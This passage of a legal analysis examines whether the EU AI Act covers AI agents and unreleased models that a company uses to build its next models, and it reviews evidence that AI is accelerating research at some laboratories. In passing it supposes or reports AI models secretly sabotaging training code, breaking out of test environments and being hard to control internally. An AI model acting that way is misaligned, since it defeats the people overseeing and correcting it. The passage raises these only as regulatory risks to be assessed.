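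Pistillo reaches the same conclusion. He reads Article 2(8) as covering the research and development that come before an AI system's own deployment, not the use of AI to produce research. He also argues that the Act's duties begin with release or entry into service. On his reading, Article 2(8) confirms that earlier work does not trigger those duties, so it is not really an exception to the Act's scope. If he is right, it cannot exempt a tool from duties that have already begun.

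The case is easier to see when the tool and the object belong to different companies. Klarna used AlphaEvolve on one of its largest machine learning systems. Over three weeks the agent explored nearly 6,000 candidate programs, and according to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius it doubled the speed of training while improving the model's quality. Klarna's work on a model it has not yet put to use would be excluded as development. But AlphaEvolve, which Google sells, would stay within the Act's scope whether a customer used it for development or to plan deliveries. The result should be the same when one company owns both the tool and the object, since Article 2(8) does not mention ownership.

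A sentence in Recital 25 provides further support. Under it, an AI system outside the scientific research exclusion remains subject to the Act even when people use it for "any research and development activity", which includes product development as well as science. If using a system for development were enough to exclude it, this sentence would have hardly any effect.

The sentence has two weaknesses as evidence. It refers only to AI systems, although other parts of the recital also mention models, so it supports the view that the Act covers the agents more directly than the view that it covers Model B inside them. And a system can only "remain" subject to the Act if the Act already applied to it. The sentence is therefore little help in deciding whether the Act covers a system that has never left the company, because lawyers still dispute whether internal use counts as putting a system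 into service. Neither weakness matters much for a tool already on the market, as AlphaEvolve has been since July 2026.

A good test of whether a company is using its agents is whether it relies on their results. If the code they write goes into Model C's training run, the company is using them, whatever else it learns. The company might argue that its agents are objects too, because its engineers record where the agents fail and use the records to improve them, so work on Model C also tests the agents. This fairly describes the period from 1 to 15 September, when the company was testing Model B and nobody depended on it. It is less convincing afterwards, because companies collect fault reports on nearly all software while people are using it. A bank does not return its credit-scoring system to development by keeping a list of the system's mistakes.

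The distinction between tool and object holds for AlphaEvolve, even though it sped up the training of the models it runs on. The Gemini model that proposes a faster routine has already finished training, and the model that benefits is a different one or a later version. The distinction would be harder to apply to a model that kept changing its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) while it worked, because tool and object would then be the same network. Even then, Article 2(8) would not remove duties that had already begun, because it covers only work done before a model is on the market or in service.

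### What remains unregulated

The Act does not exclude everything the agents do, because they are tools separate from the model they are developing, but this distinction may make little difference in practice. Suppose that on 20 November the agents detect a fault in Model C's training run, restore an earlier copy of the model and remove some of the training data. This is both development of Model C and use of an agent that runs on Model A. The Act does not apply to it as development, but any duties attached to the agent or to Model A continue.

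The provider of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce that model's risks. For Model A, these arguably include the risk that it might secretly damage other software, including Model C's training code. But the company's duties for Model A do not require it to find out what Model C can do, have a person approve the agents' changes, or slow down if the agents work faster than anyone can check. The agent systems add few duties, because writing training code is not a listed high-risk use.

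The Act would then regulate the tools but not the research process. The legislature intended this for human research teams, and no product law dictates how engineers should run their experiments. The effect is different when agents do most of the work. People who write code usually notice when a result looks dangerous or wrong, and they can object. If a company replaces them with agents, the Act does not require it to provide a substitute for this informal check.

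Article 2(8) may not exempt a model under development from every duty. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission, in a question-and-answer paper on general-purpose models, recognises duties that relate to the development phase, such as notifying the regulator when a provider expects a model to pass the Act's computing threshold.

### Where one model ends and the next begins

The argument for a permanent exclusion also depends on Model C being a new model. If it were legally the same model as Model A, the company would have placed it on the market in March, and there would be no phase before release for the exclusion to cover.

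The Act does not define what separates one model from another, so the main source on this question is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a company that departs from them should expect a dispute.

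The Commission acknowledges that models are difficult to tell apart, because developers merge the weights of different models, compress them, or train one model on another's output (distillation). It therefore uses a broad concept of a model. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the "foundational training run conducted on a large amount of data" that gives it its general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before this run. All later development by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, belongs to the same model, whether before or after release.

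A different rule applies to other companies that modify the model. As a guide, such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that this threshold applies only to these downstream companies. Further development by the original provider never results in a new model, however much computation it uses.

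Suppose Model A took 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train, and someone trains it further with another 2 × 10^25. An outside company that did this would become the provider of a new model, because the further training exceeds a third of the original amount (1 × 10^25). If Model A's developer did the same training, the result would still be Model A.

The rule is mainly meant to let a provider that updates its model every few weeks keep one set of documents up to date instead of starting again each time. It also prevents a provider from restarting the pre-market exclusion by giving an updated model a new name.

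### Two versions of Model C

The running example does not specify how the company makes Model C. The company could train Model A's weights further, or it could start with untrained weights and do a new large pre-training run. Its legal position under the guidelines would differ between the two cases, even if the agents did the same work and customers noticed no difference.

| | Model C further trained from Model A | Model C pre-trained afresh |
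|---|---|---|
| Start of lifecycle | The start of Model A's large pre-training run | 16 November 2026 |
| Placing on the market | 2 March 2026, as Model A | On release, if the company releases it; possibly earlier through internal use |
| Training from 16 November | Development of a model already on the market, so Article 2(8) does not apply | Development before release, so Article 2(8) applies |
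| Model duties | Continue without interruption | Ordinarily begin with release |

If the company trains the model further, it must keep assessing the model's systemic risks and update its technical documentation as the model changes. These duties would apply even if the company decided in April 2027 to keep the new version for its own staff. They could therefore cover an unreleased version of a model whether or not internal use counts as putting a system into service.

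A company could reasonably challenge that result. Placing a model on the market means supplying it, and nobody outside the company has received the new weights. Recital 97 also accepts that models may be modified or fine-tuned "into new models", without limiting this to companies other than the original provider. The European Commission applies the recital mainly to downstream companies, but a court could read it more widely.

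The company could also argue, within the terms of the guidelines, that training Model A's weights on a vast new body of data to build new general capabilities would count as a second large pre-training run and so start a new lifecycle. The annex on measuring computation gives this argument slight support. It refers to a model "created" by integrating existing weights, for example by using them as the starting point for training, and counts the earlier training towards the new model's total. However, the annex only covers how to count computation and does not define a model's identity. Still, the guidelines have no clear rule for a provider whose further training is as large as the original run.

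The version with fresh pre-training is simpler. Model C is a new model from 16 November, and Article 2(8) covers work on it until its release or entry into service. The agents' experiments between 1 October and 15 November come before its lifecycle begins. Model C is a separate model even though agents running on Model A wrote its training code, and it would remain so even if Model A generated part of its training data. The annex only requires that the computation used to generate data that is not publicly available, including discarded samples, count towards Model C's total.

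A successor therefore restarts the exclusion only if the company pre-trains it from scratch, and even then the released models that do the work remain covered. If the company keeps improving one base model, its work on that model stays within the Act after the first release. This distinction is hard to justify by risk, because a new pre-training run with better methods may well increase capability more than an update does, yet the provider has continuous duties only for the updated model. If the company instead makes Model C by further training Model B, the two would share a lifecycle, and Model C's status would depend on whether the company's use of Model B already counts as placing it on the market.

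The annex also does not clearly cover research done by AI. Providers need not count computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory projects that lead to more efficient training. If the agents run 1,000 experiments and put the best method into Model C's code themselves, no human has learnt the lesson. Read literally, the exception does not apply, and the provider should count the experiments under the general rule, which covers all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. This makes no difference to Model C, which passes the threshold of 10^25 operations anyway, but it could push a smaller model just below the threshold over it. The European Commission evidently wrote the exception with human researchers in mind, and it has said that its list of exceptions may change as technology evolves.

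### Testing in real-world conditions

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, even for a new model or system. The agents in the running example work on the company's own computers, some of which also run its products, which raises the question of whether their work counts as such testing.

Meszaros and colleagues point out that the Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" but not "real-world conditions" itself. Such testing tries out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, to collect data and verify that the system meets the Act's requirements. They compare it to putting a system into service in a controlled environment. For example, a hospital might use a diagnostic system for six months with the patients' consent and the authorities' approval.

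Their harder example is a system that runs in "silent mode". A device in a hospital room records conversations, diagnoses and patient data and sends them to a laboratory, but shows nothing to the doctors. Because no patient's treatment depends on the system, the developer might say it is still in development. Meszaros and colleagues think this depends on the system's intended purpose. If the developer designed it to support diagnosis, running it silently may still test it for that purpose, in which case the exclusion would not apply. If the developer is only checking the hardware, the data connection or the effect of background noise, the system may still be in development.

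The company could also run an agent designed to repair faults in a kind of silent mode, where it reads live records from the servers that run the company's chat product and proposes repairs but has no permission to carry them out. By analogy with the hospital, this may be real-world testing, because the agent is doing its intended job on real events. The case for calling it real-world testing would be stronger if the agent could also carry out its repairs, because a mistake could interrupt the service for customers. An agent that only checks whether it can connect to the servers would still be in development.

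An isolated research cluster is where these agents normally do the work they are intended for, developing models, but it is also the nearest thing an AI company has to a laboratory. A hospital ward is clearly outside the developer's laboratory, whereas an AI company's laboratory and its workplace can be the same computers. A sensible line would depend on what the agents can affect. Agents that can damage only their own experiments would count as being in a laboratory, but those that can change systems on which customers or the public depend would not, even if the same company owns those systems. An agent that breaks out of its test environment is harder to classify, because nobody planned to test it outside that environment.

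Developers of research agents could also use two methods of evasion that Meszaros and colleagues describe for medical AI. A developer could call an environment a simulation while regularly feeding it live data, for example by refreshing the agents' copy of its production systems every night. Or it could split a product into several systems, submit one for real-world testing and keep the others officially in the laboratory. The researchers expect such methods to fail because the Act applies to systems that affect people in the Union. That argument is weaker for an agent that writes training code, since its work may not affect any identifiable person until much later.

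The limit on real-world testing is in any case narrow. The Act defines such testing as testing an AI system, so the limit does not cover experiments on a model alone. The agent is a system, so testing it could be covered, but training Model C would not become real-world testing merely because a tested agent carried it out. The detailed rules on consent and approval apply to high-risk systems with listed uses, and a coding agent is not normally one of them. If the test of such an agent lost the exclusion, the Act would therefore apply but would impose few duties.

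Real-world testing must also be temporary. An agent that spends two weeks on live servers while engineers compare its repairs with their own may be undergoing a test. If it is still there six months later and the engineers have stopped checking its repairs, the company can no longer plausibly call this a test. The question is then whether the company has put the agent into service.

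## An unreleased model in daily use inside the company

Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release in 2023. The AI Act was still a draft then, and the pre-market exclusion is meant to cover a period of testing before a launch. By November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, according to the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed their company could release its strongest models safely. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

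A limited release is legally different from purely internal use. Anthropic first supplied Claude Mythos Preview to selected outside partners rather than to the public. The Act's definition of making a model available sets no minimum number of customers. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list several ways of placing a model on the market, including giving access through an API and copying the model onto a customer's infrastructure. Supplying a single business partner in the Union could therefore count as placing the model on the market. Supplying only partners outside the Union would raise the same territorial questions as any foreign laboratory's work.

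Model B in the running example has no outside users, so only the company's own use of the model, which began on 15 September 2026, could bring it under the Act before release.

### An internal agent as a system in service

The argument that the Act covers Model B starts with the agents that run on it. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The words "for own use" would have no function if a company could not supply a system to itself. Pistillo infers from other product laws that supplying a system means making it available, which a company does when it gives its employees access to an agent. The Act's definition of an AI system also makes no distinction between internal and external users.

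A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An internal tool has no sales material, so a company might claim that it never specified a purpose. Pistillo answers that if the provider intended to use the system internally, internal use is its intended purpose. A guide telling engineers how to give coding tasks to the agent would be good evidence of that intention.

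Under the Blue Guide, a product enters service when the end user first uses it in the Union for its intended purpose. The agents running on Model B entered service on 15 September, when employees moved from testing the model to working with it. The company also became a deployer that day, because it was using an AI system under its own authority. The definition of a deployer does not require the system to come from someone else.

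This part of the case is strong, but it achieves little by itself because few duties apply to a coding agent as a system. The heavier duties apply to Model B as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and under Article 2(1)(a) they depend on placing the model on the market, not on putting it into service. Recital 97 connects the system to the model.

### How Recital 97 connects the system to the model

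*Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, on ai-act-law.eu, numbers the recital's sentences. Sentences 10 to 15 concern when model duties begin, and the table shows how each applies to Model B.

| Sentence | Content | Possible effect on Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Model duties apply once the provider has placed the model on the market | No duties before that date |
| 11 | If a provider builds its own model into its own system and supplies the system or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market | Placed on the market on 15 September |
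| 12 | Model duties do not apply to a company's own model in purely internal processes, on two conditions | Exempt if the company meets both conditions |
| 13 | Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" | No exemption, because Model B is in this class |
| 14 | The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market | Outside the definition during the tests of early September |
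| 15 | The Act applies if such a model later reaches the market | Duties begin on release at the latest |

Sentence 11 is central to Pistillo's argument. Adding a user interface is enough to make a model part of a system, so nearly every model that employees can use for daily work is part of one. A model that is not part of any system, such as a set of weights that researchers load only to measure, would stay outside the Act until its release. But Model B would have counted as placed on the market on 15 September, when the agent system entered service.

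In its guidelines, the European Commission repeats sentence 11 as a special case of market placement, in addition to its list of examples. It does not limit the rule to systems that customers receive.

The company could raise two objections based on the wording of sentence 11. First, a provider can put a system into service by supplying it to an outside deployer, so the sentence might concern only systems that leave the company. Second, the sentence provides that the model duties should "continue to apply", which fits a model that is already on the market and that its provider later builds into a product. On that reading, the sentence only ensures that the duties do not lapse when the provider builds the model into the product.

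These objections make it hard to explain sentence 12. If internal use never counted as placing a model on the market, there would be no reason to exempt some internal uses, and even less reason to attach conditions. The better reading of the recital is therefore that internal use can trigger the model duties. The company could argue that the exemption only confirms something obvious, because it begins with "in any case". But a sentence confirming that internal use is never covered would not have been limited to processes that are inessential and affect nobody's rights.

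### The argument from the Act's purpose

The Act's purposes include ensuring a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, according to Article 1 as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory. Pistillo argues that leaving out internal general-purpose models would distort enforcement, because the Act would apply to internal systems built on less capable models but not to the most capable models, which have more potential to cause harm. For example, a company would have to meet the high-risk requirements for an in-house tool that ranks job applicants from December 2027, but would have almost no duties for a far more powerful model that was building its own successor.

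The legislature also had this risk in mind. Recital 110 mentions models "training other models" in its discussion of systemic risk. It would be strange to name this risk and then regulate it only after release, since a company can use an unreleased model to train others.

This argument has limits. Article 1 also aims to support innovation, and the only rules it provides for general-purpose models concern placing them on the market. Pistillo himself cites Van Eecke and Regenhardt, who describe the duties for these models as a "light" version of those for systems. The legislature may therefore have accepted that the model rules would reach less far. The Act's purpose favours the reading of Recital 97 that covers Model B, but it cannot add a provision that the Act lacks.

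### The articles without the recital

The company's best defence is to rely on the articles rather than Recital 97. Placing on the market means supplying a model, and nobody outside the company has received Model B. The legislature made putting into service a trigger only for providers of systems, and a recital cannot add a trigger that the legislature left out of the article.

Pistillo speculates that the legislature may have seen no need to mention models, because a model in service is normally part of a system. This is possible, but it would mean the legislature left an important rule about the most capable models to a recital.

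He also offers an interpretation that relies less on the recital and starts from the requirement that a company supply the model "in the course of a commercial activity". The Blue Guide explains commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. The EU's 2023 deforestation regulation defines the same phrase to include use "in the business of the operator or trader itself". If the phrase had that meaning in the AI Act, a company would place a model on the market by giving it to its own staff for their work.

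Pistillo doubts that this interpretation fits the natural meaning of the words, and he concedes that it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The definition of putting into service also refers to use "in the Union", while the definition of making available refers to use "on the Union market". The comparison with the deforestation regulation may even help the company, because that regulation's definition expressly includes a firm's own use and the corresponding definition in the AI Act does not.

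### Models used for research before release

Article 3(63) gives the company another defence. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Model B is unreleased, and the company uses it for research and development. Read literally, the exclusion would cover Model B, so none of the duties for general-purpose models would apply to it.

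This wording is more favourable to the company than the pre-market exclusion in Article 2(8), which covers work "regarding" an unreleased model and so makes the model the object of the research. A model "used for" research could also be a tool for carrying it out.

The word "prototyping" supports the opposite reading. A model used for prototyping is normally the prototype itself, and "research" and "development" in the same list probably also refer to developers trying out the model to see what it can do and how to improve it. On this reading, the exception covers Model B during the early September tests but not during its use as a coding tool.

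Sentence 14 of the recital also limits the exception to models used for the "sole purpose" of such activities, a phrase that does not appear in Article 3(63). Model B would fail that condition if employees also used it for routine programming. The company could object that a recital cannot add a condition to an article. A court might still accept the narrower reading, because courts usually interpret exceptions strictly and the recital explains the purpose of this one.

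Even on the company's preferred reading, the Article 3(63) exception ends when the model is placed on the market. If sentence 11 of Recital 97 interprets that phrase correctly, Model B was placed on the market on 15 September and the exception ended then. The company therefore has to rebut that argument before it can rely on the exception for Model B's daily use.

### The exemption for purely internal processes

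If Recital 97 does apply, the company can invoke the internal-process exemption in sentence 12. This exemption requires that the processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and that the use does not affect individuals' rights.

The European Commission infers from these conditions that using a general-purpose model internally can count as placing it on the market. Its guidelines give nine examples of market placement. Eight involve supply to someone outside the company, such as a download or a chatbot on a website. The ninth is the use of a model in an internal process that either is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union. The Commission's *General FAQ* includes the same rule in its explanation of market placement.

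Pistillo cites the ninth example to support his broad view of commercial activity, but he quotes only the words "internal processes" and leaves out the conditions. The full example shows that the Commission treats only some internal use as market placement. This still matters a great deal for enforcement because, in the Commission's view, the duties can begin even if a model never leaves the company.

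The guidelines do not explain what makes a process essential. *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), from the law firm Clifford Chance, calls the guidelines' clarifications of market placement useful but insufficient, because companies still have to assess each case. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, from the law firm Bird & Bird, starts from the basic rule that the Act applies to a model's provider only if the model is placed on the market.

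*Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025), by the law firm Weil, states that the Act generally does not apply to a model used only internally, subject to the two conditions. In its first example, a financial technology company builds a model that gives its staff investment recommendations. Clients have no access to the model, but the company is still its provider under the Act because the model is essential to the service and influences what happens to clients. In the second example, a company builds a model that helps employees draft internal reports and summarise their work. This model is outside the Act because no external product depends on it and it has no impact on individuals.

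By contrast, Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, warns that companies cannot assume the Act excludes models they keep in-house and never release to the public. A break-in involving an internal OpenAI model prompted the article. Andrš considers the question especially important for AI that creates new versions of itself.

Weil and Andrš disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both accept that the Act can cover some internal models, but they start from different positions. Weil's presumption suits an ordinary business that uses a model for office work, but it is less suitable for an AI laboratory whose business depends on the work its internal model does. Weil also does not discuss the recital's sentence on systemic-risk models.

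The condition about people's rights could also be hard to meet with a general-purpose model, because employees can use it for so many things. If the personnel department used Model B to compare employees for promotion, that would probably affect those employees' rights. An agent that searched customers' conversations for training data might affect the customers' right to the protection of personal data. The exemption applies when a company uses a model for "purely" internal processes that meet both conditions, so one department's use could end the exemption for the whole company. To rely on it, the company would need to know and control what all its employees did with Model B.

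### The sentence on systemic-risk models

Sentence 13 may rule out the exemption for Model B, which is in the systemic-risk class. The sentence directly follows the exemption, and "always" most naturally means that the exemption does not apply to the most capable models. On this reading, it would not matter whether the process is essential or affects anyone's rights.

The company could reply that systemic-risk models should always be subject only to the "relevant" obligations, and that no obligation is relevant before the model reaches the market. The sentence would then mean only that a released systemic-risk model must meet the extra duties for its class. But other parts of the Act already impose those duties, so there would be little reason to place the sentence after the exemption.

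In its guidelines, the European Commission discusses market placement without mentioning sentence 13, and its ninth example does not distinguish between models with and without systemic risk. A company would take a risk by inferring from this that the Commission applies the exemption to both, because the list of examples is only illustrative and the Commission tells companies to read it in line with Recital 97.

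Sentence 13 is part of a recital and cannot create a duty, but the internal-process exemption in sentence 12 exists only in the same recital. A company that relies on the exemption therefore cannot easily ignore sentence 13. If it rejects the whole recital, it loses the exemption and must rely on its argument from the articles that internal use is not supply. That argument is consistent, but it also requires the company to reject the Commission's ninth example.

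The Commission could also try to apply the duties from when a model reaches the computing threshold instead of from first use. According to its guidelines, a provider must comply with the systemic-risk duties from the moment its model qualifies as a systemic-risk model. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Because companies allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. Model B's provider could therefore have to notify the Commission well before September.

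However, these duties fall on a provider, and the company is the provider of Model B only if it places Model B on the market. The European Commission's FAQ is ambiguous on this point. It calls for notification of systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market" in one place, and when providers are "developing" such a model in another. If the duty to notify depends on plans for release, a company that trained Model B as a possible product should have notified the Commission even if it later kept the model internal, but a company that never intended a release would not have to notify unless its internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

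### Whether building the next commercial model is essential

If sentence 13 does not override the exemption, Model B's eligibility for it depends mainly on whether building Model C is "essential for providing a product or a service to third parties".

The company could argue that Model B is useful but not essential. Its engineers built Model A without Model B, and they could finish Model C with Model A or with more staff, although more slowly. Weil's summary of the conditions supports this argument because it applies "essential" to "the model". But in both the recital and the Commission's guidelines, "essential" describes the process for which the company uses the model. The company cannot provide Model C without training it, so the training is an essential process even if people could have done more of the work.

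A company might gradually lose its ability to manage without Model B as engineers leave, skills fade and the code becomes too complex for the remaining staff. If the duties depended on losing that ability, they would begin on a date that nobody could identify, and a company could postpone them by claiming that it could still work without the model. A test based on the process avoids this problem, because the company knows which processes it has given to the model.

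A stronger argument for the company is that it is not yet "providing" Model C, since nobody is receiving it and the company may decide in April 2027 not to release it. Similarly, a pharmaceutical company looking for a new drug is not yet providing a medicine. In Weil's financial example, by contrast, the staff were using the model for a service that clients were already receiving. If every step towards a possible future product were essential to providing it, the exemption would be of little use to any company that develops products.

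The company could also argue that the Act deliberately does not regulate development before release. This argument is less persuasive, because the pre-market exclusion would still cover the work on Model C. The question is whether the Act imposes separate duties for Model B, a finished model in regular use.

On the other side, building models is an AI company's main business. Training Model C creates the product itself, unlike payroll and internal reports, which support whatever the company sells. The exemption could therefore still cover an AI company's office work but not its model development. It would also be odd to treat a tool that helps an adviser serve one client as essential, but not the process that creates a product for millions of customers.

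The better view is that the process is essential while the company is building Model C as a candidate for sale. The option not to release the model should not change this, since companies can cancel almost any product before launch. But if the company had really decided to build Model C only for its own staff, the process would not be essential to providing a product to third parties, and this condition of the exemption would be met. The case for coverage would then depend on the rights condition or on sentence 13.

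It may be easier to show that Model B is essential to a product the company already sells. Employees have used Model B for coding since 15 September, and the company sells Model A as a chat product. If they use Model B to write or repair the chat product's software, or to generate training data for Model A's next update, the process serves existing customers. A regulator would probably look for such uses first, because they do not depend on whether the company ever releases Model C.

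The agent system has been in service since 15 September. If Recital 97 is a valid guide to the meaning of "placing on the market", Model B has probably been subject to the model duties since the same date, either because of sentence 13 or because its coding work supports a product already on sale. If neither ground applies, the likely date is 1 October, when Model B's agents began to build Model C. The only step in serious doubt is whether the Court of Justice would rely on a recital to treat a model as placed on the market when nobody outside the company has received it. The Commission has a good argument that it should, but no binding provision states the rule directly.

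### A company that never releases a model

A company can keep all its models internal and still sell what they produce, such as drugs discovered with an unreleased general-purpose model. The recital refers to any product or service, not only AI services, and the discovery process is arguably essential to providing the drugs. As with Weil's financial company, it would not matter that customers have no access to the model.

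By contrast, a company that uses its model only to trade with its own money has no clients, and the people on the other side of its trades are not buying a service from it. Its trading would therefore not be essential to a product or service for third parties. The company might qualify for the exemption if its model did not affect anyone's rights, even though its trades could influence a large market.

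The hardest case is a laboratory that is funded by investors and uses each model to build the next one. It sells nothing, so its research cannot be essential to a product it already provides. It may hope to sell a model eventually, but it can keep those plans vague for years. The exemption's product condition would then be easiest to meet for a company with very capable models and no outside users who might notice their faults. If its work also affected nobody's rights, only sentence 13 would prevent it from qualifying for the exemption.

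*Avoision* is a term for conduct on the border between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) applies it to behaviour that the AI Act may technically permit but can lead to results contrary to the Act's intent, such as harm or weaker fundamental rights in the Union. A laboratory that kept a model internal to escape the Act's model duties would fit this description. But companies can have other reasons to keep a model internal, including the safety concerns that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were reported to have. The exemption does not depend on motive, so a company that considered its model too dangerous to sell would be in the same legal position as one that was avoiding the Act.

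## Released models that do the company's research

The company in the running example released Model A in the Union on 2 March 2026, so it must meet all the Act's duties for a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Since 1 October, agents running on Model A have also helped to build Model C. It is less clear what the Act requires of a company whose released model does its research, and this question matters more as AI does more of that research.

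### How much AI speeds up research at two companies

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

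METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

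*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could accelerate other AI developers.

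A doubling of progress implies a much larger increase in the work that researchers get done, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If AI speeds up only the methods, these must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
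2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour. The labour would therefore have to increase by a factor of about four to nine.
3. The easiest discoveries come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for the current increase is a factor of ten.

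The result is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally put the increase at about twelve. In a separate calculation, Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

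Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version expressed less confidence, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met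 the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own work in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in an interview reported by The News International that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless AI had only kept progress on its earlier trend, or the gains came after the October report.

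None of this evidence separates released models from internal ones. The twelvefold increase that Anthropic's staff reported came from internal models, so the most productive research agents may run on models like Model B. The Act's duties for Model A may therefore cover only part of the research.

### The duties of Model A's provider

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The company must keep technical documentation on Model A, including its architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also describe the model's capabilities and limits to businesses that build on it. These duties, like those on copyright and training content, mostly concern how the company made Model A and what customers can do with it. The required disclosures would show that an earlier model had helped train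 Model A, but hardly anything about Model A's later work on Model C.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, and these cover more of the company's internal work. According to the European Commission's summary, the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the development, placing on the market or use of these models. It must also test the models against deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, and protect them and their physical infrastructure from theft and misuse.

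Training Model C with agents that run on Model A is a use of Model A. The duty in Article 55 does not exempt use by the company's own research department. The company must assess and reduce the risk that Model A sabotages Model C's training code, if the harm could reach the scale of a systemic risk. But Article 55 does not specify how to do this, and it does not limit how much research a model may do.

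### Notifying the Commission while a model is in training

The company may also have to notify the European Commission of Model C itself. Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, the two-week deadline starts when a model meets the condition for systemic risk "or it becomes known that it will be met".

The company will know by 16 November that Model C will pass 10^25 operations, because its main training run starts that day with a budget above the threshold. The notification would then be due by 30 November, months before the run ends. If the company fixed the budget in October, the deadline would fall before the run began.

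As with Model B, the company could reply that it is not yet Model C's provider. But it is building Model C as a possible product, and waiting until release would defeat the rule's purpose of giving the Commission early warning.

The Commission's guidelines count the computing power that Model A uses to generate private training data towards the new model's total, which can make the notification due earlier. Suppose a company plans to pre-train a smaller model with 8 × 10^24 operations, on private texts that Model A generates with another 3 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the smaller model passes the 10^25 threshold although its own training run does not. The company could know this before Model A generates any of the texts.

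The provider may argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that it learns about in some other way. A notification only has to contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, so the AI Office would learn that Model C exists and roughly how much computing power it needs, but not necessarily that agents are building it.

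### The Code of Practice and companies that have not signed it

Most large developers rely on the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) for what Article 55 requires in practice. Expert working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted its chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Each signatory writes a Framework explaining how it measures systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. It then applies the Framework to a particular model in a Model Report, and sends both documents to the AI Office.

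By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code, while xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land reported.

A company that does not sign the Code must still meet every obligation in Articles 52, 53 and 55. It must show compliance by "alternative adequate means" and explain to the European Commission why they are adequate. Meta therefore doesn't have to follow the Code's procedures or write a Model Report in the Code's format, but it must still assess the risks that Article 55 covers. Under the Code, even a signatory's adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

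### AI research as a source of systemic risk

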